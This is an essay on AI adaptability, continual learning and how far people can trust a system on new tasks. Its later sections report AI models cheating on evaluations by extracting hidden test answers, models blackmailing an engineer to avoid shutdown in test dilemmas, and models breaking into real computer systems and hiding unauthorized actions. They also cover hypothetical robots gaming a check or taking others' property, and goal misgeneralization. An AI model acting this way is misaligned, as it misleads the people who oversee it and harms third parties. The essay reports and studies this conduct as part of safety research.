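OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgement where their instructions "don't explicitly address" a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

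OpenAI warns against two opposite errors in the new version of its Model Spec. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it writes that a model which follows instructions only literally fails where its abilities are most needed, in cases that people didn't fully anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants a model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think again. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that she will change her mind as if she already had.

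A clear instruction settles what a user has asked for, though an agent may still be uncertain whether she has chosen well. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can easily confuse these two questions. For example, it could estimate a 90% chance that she will later regret her decision and conclude that she "really" wants the opposite. It can instead tell her why it expects her to regret the decision and let her decide.

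OpenAI took a similar position on larger questions in March 2026. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that the company wants models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. So when its instructions don't cover a situation, a model should try to work out what the people it works for want rather than act on its own idea of what would be good for the world.

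According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can. It should check with the user when it expects she might not endorse her request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. In a written answer, the model can cover both versions of an unclear question, but the agent can't both keep and delete the reports.

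Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a document that relies on judgement. OpenAI can't tell a model in advance how disruptive a question would be to a particular office manager, so the examples have to show how to weigh an interruption against a possible mistake, and the most useful examples would be close calls.

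He also regrets a change in how OpenAI classifies risks. The old version separated pursuing the wrong objective from making mistakes while carrying out the right one. The new version groups both under failures that originate with the model. The distinction seems worth keeping, because a clarifying question can prevent the first kind of failure but does little to prevent the second. An agent that knows it should archive the reports can still put them in the wrong folder.

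OpenAI also used to have a fixed rule that its models must control and communicate side effects, the unintended consequences of their actions. This is now a default that a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but reports Anthropic's Claude Opus's assessment that it may make no practical difference. There is some case for letting a user who owns the files accept the risk of a quick clean-up, but it is weaker when the side effects fall on someone else, such as a colleague who still needs one of the reports.

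The guidance on context could also cause trouble. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally when possible, without generalising too far or overriding the details of her request. That suits small matters such as the tone of a letter. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the model would do better to state its assumption. A manager can correct the model's inference only if she sees it, for example in a note such as "You usually archive these, so I did the same."

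OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new version. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests the company released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. The Model Spec covers everything from conflicting instructions to honesty and style, so a model could follow most of it and still delete the reports without asking.

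## Improvising on a job and remembering what was learned

An agent that understands its instructions perfectly may still find that the kettle it needs is broken. A good worker finds another way to do the job and remembers it next time. Exams rarely test either ability, because they supply everything a candidate needs and end before she can use what she learned from them.

### Finding another way

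Suppose a kitchen robot switches on the kettle and the water stays cold. It first has to notice that its plan has failed. Otherwise, it will wait forever or pour cold water over the coffee. Then it has to find what else is available, such as a hob, a microwave and a saucepan. It has to see that a saucepan, which people mostly use for cooking, can also boil water for a drink. Finally, it has to check that the new method serves the purpose. A saucepan heats water well but pours badly, so the robot may also need a jug.

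Noticing a failure depends on memory. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test of robot control, GPT-6 Astra had to put a block into a box in four different layouts, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Astra succeeded in all four with its full equipment, but in only two when the researchers removed the record of its earlier actions. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts make a very small test, but the explanation is plausible, since a system with no record of its attempts can't tell that it is repeating them.

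The same tests showed that a model can recognise an object without knowing how to use it. One model correctly identified a cooking pot but held it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the researchers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

### Puzzles for improvisers

Researchers first tested improvisation with written problems. *MacGyver* (Tian et al., 2023) collected 1,683 problems that call for unconventional uses of everyday objects and gave them to people and to models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. People did well with familiar situations and badly where they lacked specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible steps. They did better when prompted to check and revise each step, or to think broadly about what each object could do before choosing a plan. The robot likewise needs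 to check its steps and look for new uses of objects when its kettle breaks.

A written answer is never tested against a real obstacle, so other researchers used escape games, in which the player has to get out of a room using what is in it. *EscapeBench* (2024) has 36 game settings, each in three versions that share a solution but differ in how clear the descriptions are and how much feedback the player gets. In early trials, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had particular trouble recognising unstated goals and forming creative strategies. Both models date from 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

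*AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests sixteen models on 270 puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The agent can inspect an object or use a tool, and the game returns either a result or an error message, for example that something is missing. A successful step may reveal new objects, which an agent will miss if it lists what is available only at the start. The agent solves a puzzle only by submitting the correct final answer, which makes marking objective. However, the designers have planted a solution and the tools for it in each puzzle, whereas when a kettle breaks, the kitchen may not contain a substitute.

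### What a time horizon measures

On a longer job, more things can go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A simple curve of this kind is

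*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model's 99% horizon would be just under five minutes.

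In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The growth up to March 2025 seems to have come mainly from greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning. A time horizon therefore partly measures resourcefulness, since few people or models get through a day's programming without something failing.

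A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the METR tasks that take a person eight hours. Models usually finish much faster than people do, so the figure doesn't mean that the model works alone for eight hours. The success rate also doesn't extend to all eight-hour work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's human testers know no more about the project than a new employee or freelancer would, so someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

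Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a January note by one of the measure's creators, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models saw the screen poorly. In the same note, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. That model is now old, but the gap between its horizons for software and for making coffee is a good reason not to assume that a software horizon applies to kitchen work.

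Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the human times are estimated, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

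The larger doubt is about work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

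Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's reports and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Some of that difference may come from extrapolation, because Naam derived the estimates from a different index of benchmark scores. Even a much smaller gap would matter to an employer. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that models do worse on its messier ones.

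### An unfamiliar body

Language models get most of their experience from text and code, so controlling a humanoid robot tests how well they can apply it to a very different kind of task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, playing a tune on a toy piano and pouring water through a coffee dripper without spilling more than 5% of it.

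Each model had five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene. It could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. The evaluators then tested it in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It started each test scene with only a copy of those files.

| Model | Overall score | Successful episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
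| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The overall score is higher than the success rate because it includes credit for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

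The dishwasher and laundry tasks require skilled handling more than clever planning. RoboColiseum found that four general-purpose models beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but that a specialised program beat all four at handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Anthropic's researchers found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. A household robot might therefore do best with a general model for dealing with surprises and a specialised one for handling objects such as plates.

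### Routes nobody wanted

An agent that is good at finding alternative ways to reach a goal will also find ones its user would have forbidden. A robot told to heat water until the thermometer reads 93 degrees could pass the test without doing the work by holding the thermometer over the flame. A robot that has run out of milk could exceed its permission by taking a bottle from a neighbour's doorstep. In both cases the robot notices a problem and finds a new use for what is available, but fails at the last step, which is to check its plan against everything the user wants, including what she didn't mention.

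A test that is good enough for a weak agent can fail with a more resourceful one, which can think of more improper solutions to try. Suppose a test catches 99% of improper solutions, and an agent is willing to submit whatever passes. If the agent can think of three independent improper solutions, it has about a 3% chance of getting at least one through. If it can think of 200, the chance is about 87%.

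This happened in METR's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, conducted in June before the model's release. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

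METR searches for such behaviour before it publishes a score. Software and people flag suspicious runs, several reviewers examine them, and METR rescores them where necessary. This protects the measurement, but it doesn't make the model behave better on a customer's computer.

OpenAI worked on the behaviour itself, and describes its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as better at respecting the limits of a task, whether set by the user or implied by the surroundings. OpenAI tested this with computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and reports that Astra caused fewer harmful or unwanted outcomes than any other leading model in the comparison. The test ran without two protections that users of its work products normally have, an automatic review and a policy on confirming actions. Adding its default protections improved the results further.

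Combining training with review makes sense because training reduces improper attempts and review can stop some of the rest. Neither requires making the model less resourceful. Removing its ability to find new uses for things, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested, would prevent the robot from stealing the milk, but also from working around the broken kettle.

### Where a lesson can be kept

Once the robot has found that the kettle is broken and the saucepan works, it should not have to discover this again tomorrow. Continual learning means learning during use and keeping the result for later tasks. A system built on a language model can keep a lesson in three places. The first is the context, which is the text the model is currently working from, including its recent observations and actions. The second is notes or other files that the system writes and reads later. The third is the model's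 parameters, also called weights, which change when its developers train it further.

| Where | What it keeps | What it costs | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Recent events in full detail | More computing as the record grows | Everything, once the session ends, unless something saves it |
| Notes and files | Facts, instructions and working code | Time to write, find and update them | Whatever the model didn't think to write down |
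| Weights | Skills and habits, including ones that are hard to describe | Training data, computing and new tests | Possibly older skills, and usually the details of single events |

The amount of processing a long context requires is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps in a day, and each step adds 500 tokens to its record. The record ends the day at 100,000 tokens, but an agent that rereads all of it at every step will have processed about 10 million. Developers can reduce this processing by storing intermediate calculations or summarising older parts of the record, though a summary may drop a detail that matters later. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much a model can lose when its harness discards its earlier reasoning.

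Notes are easy to make and last as long as anyone wants. People can read them, correct them and copy them to a thousand other robots, which gets around the limit on human communication that Griffiths described. But notes can go out of date. If someone replaces the kettle and the robot's file still contains the note "kettle broken, use saucepan", the robot will keep boiling water in a saucepan. The model should therefore record when and why it wrote each note, and the system should sometimes check whether the note is still true.

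Changing the weights is the closest of the three to what happens when a person practises. It can capture things that few people could put into words, such as how hard to grip a wet plate. But the same weights serve many tasks, so an adjustment that improves the handling of plates may make the model worse at something unrelated. Researchers call a severe case catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this risk, developers can mix old examples in with the new ones, or leave the original weights alone and train a small added set, as Binz and colleagues did to make Centaur. Developers can remove the added set if it causes trouble. A company also has to be careful about training one shared model on what happens in many homes, because the model could reveal details from one household in another.

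### Whether models improve on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who later questioned Sutton about learning from experience, expected slower AI progress mainly because models lack continual learning. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described trying to use language models for jobs on his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. They were fairly good at these jobs, but he could not help them improve over time as he would an employee. A model might learn his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. He thought people's usefulness comes more from building up context, examining their own failures and picking up small improvements as they practise than from raw intelligence.

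Patel anticipated the reply that models can take notes. He asked readers to imagine a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. No student would learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they became.

The humanoid test comes close to Patel's thought experiment, since every test episode began with a fresh copy of the model that had only the files from practice. In one task, GPT-6.2 Astra played the right tune on a toy piano every time. A toy piano is far easier than a saxophone, because the player only has to press the right keys in the right order. But Patel's comparison also underrates how useful notes are to a machine that can run them. The model could leave itself code that repeats a movement exactly, whereas a saxophone student can't receive a working set of finger movements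 from the previous student.

The dishes and the laundry fit his argument better. The models didn't learn these skills from five practice episodes and a folder of files, though the scores alone don't show whether they needed a better memory, more practice or better control of the hands. The pot in the RoboColiseum test shows that it's hard to guess in advance which of the two kinds of skill a task needs. Picking up a pot seems to depend on touch, but one sentence about the handles was enough to fix the problem.

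Office work is closer to what Patel had in mind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of both, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

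These results support Patel's conclusion that a high benchmark score doesn't make a model a good employee, but they are weaker evidence for his explanation. A model might fall short because it doesn't know how Epoch likes its charts, which it could learn on the job. It might also have poor judgement about which research questions are worth asking, and a month of feedback might not fix that. To find out which problem a model has, researchers could let it keep its notes through a month of corrected work, then compare it with a fresh copy on the next month's tasks. A new employee doing the same work would show how much improvement to expect.

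Based on evidence from 2026, Patel's objection is now much weaker for lessons that can be written down in words or code. It is still serious for skills that need long practice and for the many small preferences that an employee picks up without being told. The humanoid test covered only five practice episodes per task, while an employee has months to learn a job.

### A system that changes after its test

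Artificial Analysis started all ten test scenes for a task from the same set of files. If the robot had kept adding to its notes, the system would have changed between the first scene and the tenth, and an average over the ten would not have exactly described the system in either. A robot at work keeps adding to its notes, so after a year in one kitchen its files may contain hundreds of lessons that were not there when its makers tested it. Further training would also change the robot, in ways that are harder to inspect than a file.

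Most of those lessons should make the robot better, but a resourceful system can also learn a bad shortcut. If the robot once saved time by skipping the check that the hob was off, and nothing went wrong, it may write down the shorter procedure and follow it every morning. The householder can delete that line if she finds it. She could also restore the robot's files from when its makers tested it, though that would also erase useful lessons, such as where she keeps the cups.

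## Why adaptability matters for trusting a system with new tasks

A household robot that keeps learning will eventually face a job its makers never tested. A pipe may burst while the householder is away, or a neighbour may ask to borrow the oven. The householder must decide before leaving whether to trust the robot with whatever comes up. Trusting it here means letting it act without checking each step, and expecting it to do what the householder wants or say that it can't.

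### The argument and its weak point

The case for basing such trust on adaptability has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can test a system in advance on a novel task, because a novel task is one its designers did not foresee.
2. Trust in a system on a novel task therefore has to rest on some quality that it showed on earlier tasks and will still have on the new one.
3. A record of success in familiar conditions is not such a quality by itself, because the success may depend on those conditions.
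4. The ability to notice what is new about a task, and to handle it, does carry over.
5. So trust on novel tasks has to rest on that ability.

Marcus and Davis did much to link flexible understanding to trust. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, they call for machines that can deal with "problems that are novel, and variations that have not been seen before". In a newspaper article, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), they give the example of a young child who meets a cheese grater for the first time and can work out why the holes have sharp edges and which part to hold. They argue that nobody could trust a household robot that didn't understand such basic things about the world. Their argument doesn't depend on machines failing at this particular example, and current models can explain a cheese grater well.

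An owner can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task instead of the system. People trust a lift, which has no adaptability, because engineers have closed off its surroundings so that almost nothing new can happen in the shaft. The same approach works for a factory robot in a cage. It doesn't suit a kitchen, which would be of little use if it were closed off in the same way.

The argument for trusting an adaptable system assumes that its adaptability will carry over to new tasks, which is doubtful. Evaluators can measure adaptability only on tasks that somebody chose, so a good score is itself a record of past success. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered unfamiliar grid games but never managed to do the laundry when it controlled a robot. It seems safe to make the weaker claim that success on many dissimilar new tasks is better evidence of how a system will do on the next new task than the same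 amount of success on familiar ones.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the robot has made coffee 300 times without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a record would be

(1 − *p*)^300

A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and one that fails more often has a lower chance. After 300 trials without a failure, the householder can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

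| Trials without a failure | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below about 10% |
| 300 | below about 1% |
| 3,000 | below about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | below about 0.01% |

This method can't practically confirm that a system's error rate is very low. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). Confirming that rate through flights alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also have to study how a system could fail. US nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of possible failures in a reactor.

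The figures in the table hold only for tasks that come up in the same way and in the same proportions as those in the trials. If one kitchen job in a thousand involves something the robot can't handle, such as a gas leak, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen jobs include no such case. Yet a robot that does ten jobs a day has a 97% chance of meeting at least one within a year. If the testers only asked for coffee in kitchens where everything worked, they would not find the problem however many trials they ran.

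Testers can learn more about how the robot handles surprises by giving it unfamiliar tasks. If it succeeds at 30 unrelated new tasks, with one attempt at each, its failure rate on tasks of that sort is probably below 10%. This is a much weaker figure than 1%, but it covers the unfamiliar tasks the householder wants to know about. It still holds only if the next surprise is no stranger than the 30 the testers thought of.

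### Good at the wrong thing

A robot that has learned the wrong goal will use its resourcefulness to pursue that goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its makers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem.

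Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. A computer generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising moves and had to learn to play. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

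The reward was correct throughout. In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience distinguished them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one the agent could walk through, it kept going right all 114 times it reached it.

A robot that freezes in an unfamiliar kitchen can do only limited damage. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about much worse situations. Adaptability then increases the danger, because it helps the agent achieve that goal in more places.

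This is a problem for Marcus and Davis's expectation that some worries about harmful goals would go away once machines had a rich understanding of the world. They reasoned that a machine that can't conceive of harm can't follow an instruction to avoid it. Understanding seems necessary for following such an instruction, but it isn't sufficient, since a con artist can understand harm very well and still cause it.

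More varied training helps a great deal. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. With a novel task, designers don't know which two things that always appeared together in training will appear separately.

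Learning during use may help here too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without reward information, and correctly pursued the coin. So a system can sometimes adapt its goal as well as its methods. An agent that can tell that the coin and the wall are now in different places at least has reason to question which one it should pursue, and in a kitchen it could ask someone which goal they intended.

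### How far good behaviour carries over

Developers of language models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend, but the training can't include every situation the model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far the effects of this training extend by testing Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent him from shutting it down.

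The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of around 85 million tokens.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These look quite different from the test, where the model itself has to act, yet about 3 million tokens of them worked as well as the 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test helped less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than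 the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it right actions. The conclusion fits their results, although they admit they don't fully understand why their methods work.

Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

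Some of these cases look like CoinRun with much higher stakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models used their skills during security tests to break into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A mistake in setting up the test environment had given them internet access, and they were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a similar British one partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

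The two accounts from Anthropic conflict less than they seem to. In controlled experiments, Kutasov and colleagues found that some training methods carry over well but the most obvious one doesn't. They mostly used older and smaller models, though, and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is seven months more recent and comes from a team that investigates how current models go wrong.

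*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers further hopeful evidence. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten kinds of behaviour. Good aims can carry over to situations outside the training data, but nobody can yet predict how far they will do so in a particular model, which someone would need to know before trusting it with a new task.

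### Recognising what it doesn't know

A robot that has never dealt with a burst pipe can still be trustworthy if it recognises its inexperience, turns off the water and phones for help. Marcus expects a generally intelligent system to do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and have "the wisdom to know the difference".

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the humanoid test, asks models factual questions and measures how often, on those they fail to answer correctly, they guessed instead of admitting that they didn't know. In the firm's October 2026 report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These differences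 are large enough to be meaningful even though the models ran at different effort settings.

The model that mastered the grid games has the highest of these rates, so a model can be excellent at learning new tasks and still guess most of the time when it doesn't know a fact. In a game, guessing is a low-risk way to learn, because the next picture shows whether the guess was right. A factual question gives no such feedback, and many real jobs give it too late.

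A model with a high guessing rate can still get most of its answers right. Suppose one model knows the answers to 800 out of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, so 118 of its 918 answers (13%) are wrong. Another model knows only 600 answers but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so 16 of its 616 answers (3%) are wrong. Someone who can easily check each answer would prefer the first model, because it gets 200 more questions right. For a task that nobody can check until it's finished, the second may well be the better choice.

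Making a model larger or more specialised doesn't reliably solve the problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise that a made-up concept doesn't exist. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at this up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version was much worse. A medical version of Google's Gemma did better than the ordinary model, but specialised versions of Mistral did worse than the original.

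Part of a model's error may not show up in its own uncertainty at all. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the probability *p*M that a model gives to each piece of text with the probability *p*O from a stronger model. The disagreement is δ = log *p*M − log *p*O, and its average square splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

In Chakrabarti's analysis, the model's own uncertainty affects only the squared average, so the model can't infer any of the variance from how unsure it is. The variance made up 31% of the total in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49% in one with 14 billion. These are small models by 2026 standards, so the trend may not continue. If it does, a model that reports its uncertainty honestly will still give no warning of many of its mistakes.

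### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents can both succeed at 90% of their tasks and deserve very different amounts of trust. One always succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other ten. The other has a 90% chance on every task, every time. Rabanser and colleagues separate these cases with a measure of consistency,

*C* = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.

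Consistency matters for new tasks because it makes a trial informative. If the first agent succeeds once at a new task, its owner knows it will succeed again. She learns almost nothing from one success by the second agent, which has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. But an agent that always failed would also score 1 for consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

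Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each model five times on every task. Ability improved greatly over those two years, but overall reliability, which they score by combining consistency, robustness to changes and how well a model's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly. It improved moderately on a set of customer-service tasks and hardly at all on a more open-ended set of research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always choose the same one. If that explanation is right, resourcefulness makes models somewhat less consistent.

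Most of the models kept working when the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail, but many did worse when someone worded the same request differently. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a similar weakness using a stricter score, which requires a model to handle ten slightly different versions of a request. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% and the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 83% to 40%. GPT-5's score would have fallen to around 66% if its failures had been independent, so they evidently clustered on particular requests. This clustering makes trying a request out a better guide to whether the model will handle it reliably.

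The models had become better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. That confidence had improved less at distinguishing successes from failures. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an owner decide which tasks to check.

These results come from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and from models that companies have since replaced. The newest models may well be more consistent, but it still makes sense to measure consistency separately because a rising success rate doesn't guarantee it.

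### Where people expect a machine to fail

Trust also depends on whether the person assigning tasks can tell where a system is likely to fail. If she can't, she may give it tasks it does badly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a more capable model can therefore perform worse in practice.

One thought experiment compares two models. The first can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. The second can do the same arithmetic and also multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it do advanced calculus will assume that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets all the single-variable questions wrong, a third of the total. The first model, which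 she uses only for arithmetic, gets everything right.

To find out how people draw such conclusions, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. The team trained a small language model to predict people's revisions and used it to compare people's expectations with how eight models actually performed.

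When a mistake was counted as no worse than a missed opportunity, people's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best. When users would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 had the worst score of the eight models, 0.379, against 0.392 for the small model Alpaca. The gap is small, but GPT-4 scored lower despite being far more capable. Another large model correctly worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic, which hardly anyone would do.

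GPT-4 is long out of date, current models have fewer such gaps, and people have had years to get used to language models. Participants also saw only one answer before judging, and Vafa and colleagues note that expectations may change as people learn more. The mechanism could still persist, because people who use a model that does most things well get little practice in noticing what it does badly.

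### The case for familiar mistakes

Vafa and colleagues' results support a rival view, that a trustworthy machine should be more like a person. On this view, the best model succeeds and fails where people expect it to. A supervisor who knows how people make mistakes could then check the parts of a new task that a person would find difficult. That knowledge wouldn't help her with a machine whose abilities follow a strange pattern. Research on representational alignment, which studies how closely a machine's internal representations match people's, is motivated by a similar hope that people and machines can understand each other.

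This is a better argument for human-like machines than most, because it applies to tasks that nobody has tested. Developers can reproduce human mistakes quite well in one narrow field, as they did with Maia, a chess program that imitates human players. But the argument holds only if the machine fails where people do. A machine that only sounds human may be worse than one that doesn't, because its fluent answers lead users to expect a human pattern of ability that it doesn't have.

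Familiar errors can also do as much harm as strange ones. Tired drivers still crash, even though everyone knows they miss things. Predicting a mistake helps only when somebody can prevent it, and a householder who is away for the weekend can't.

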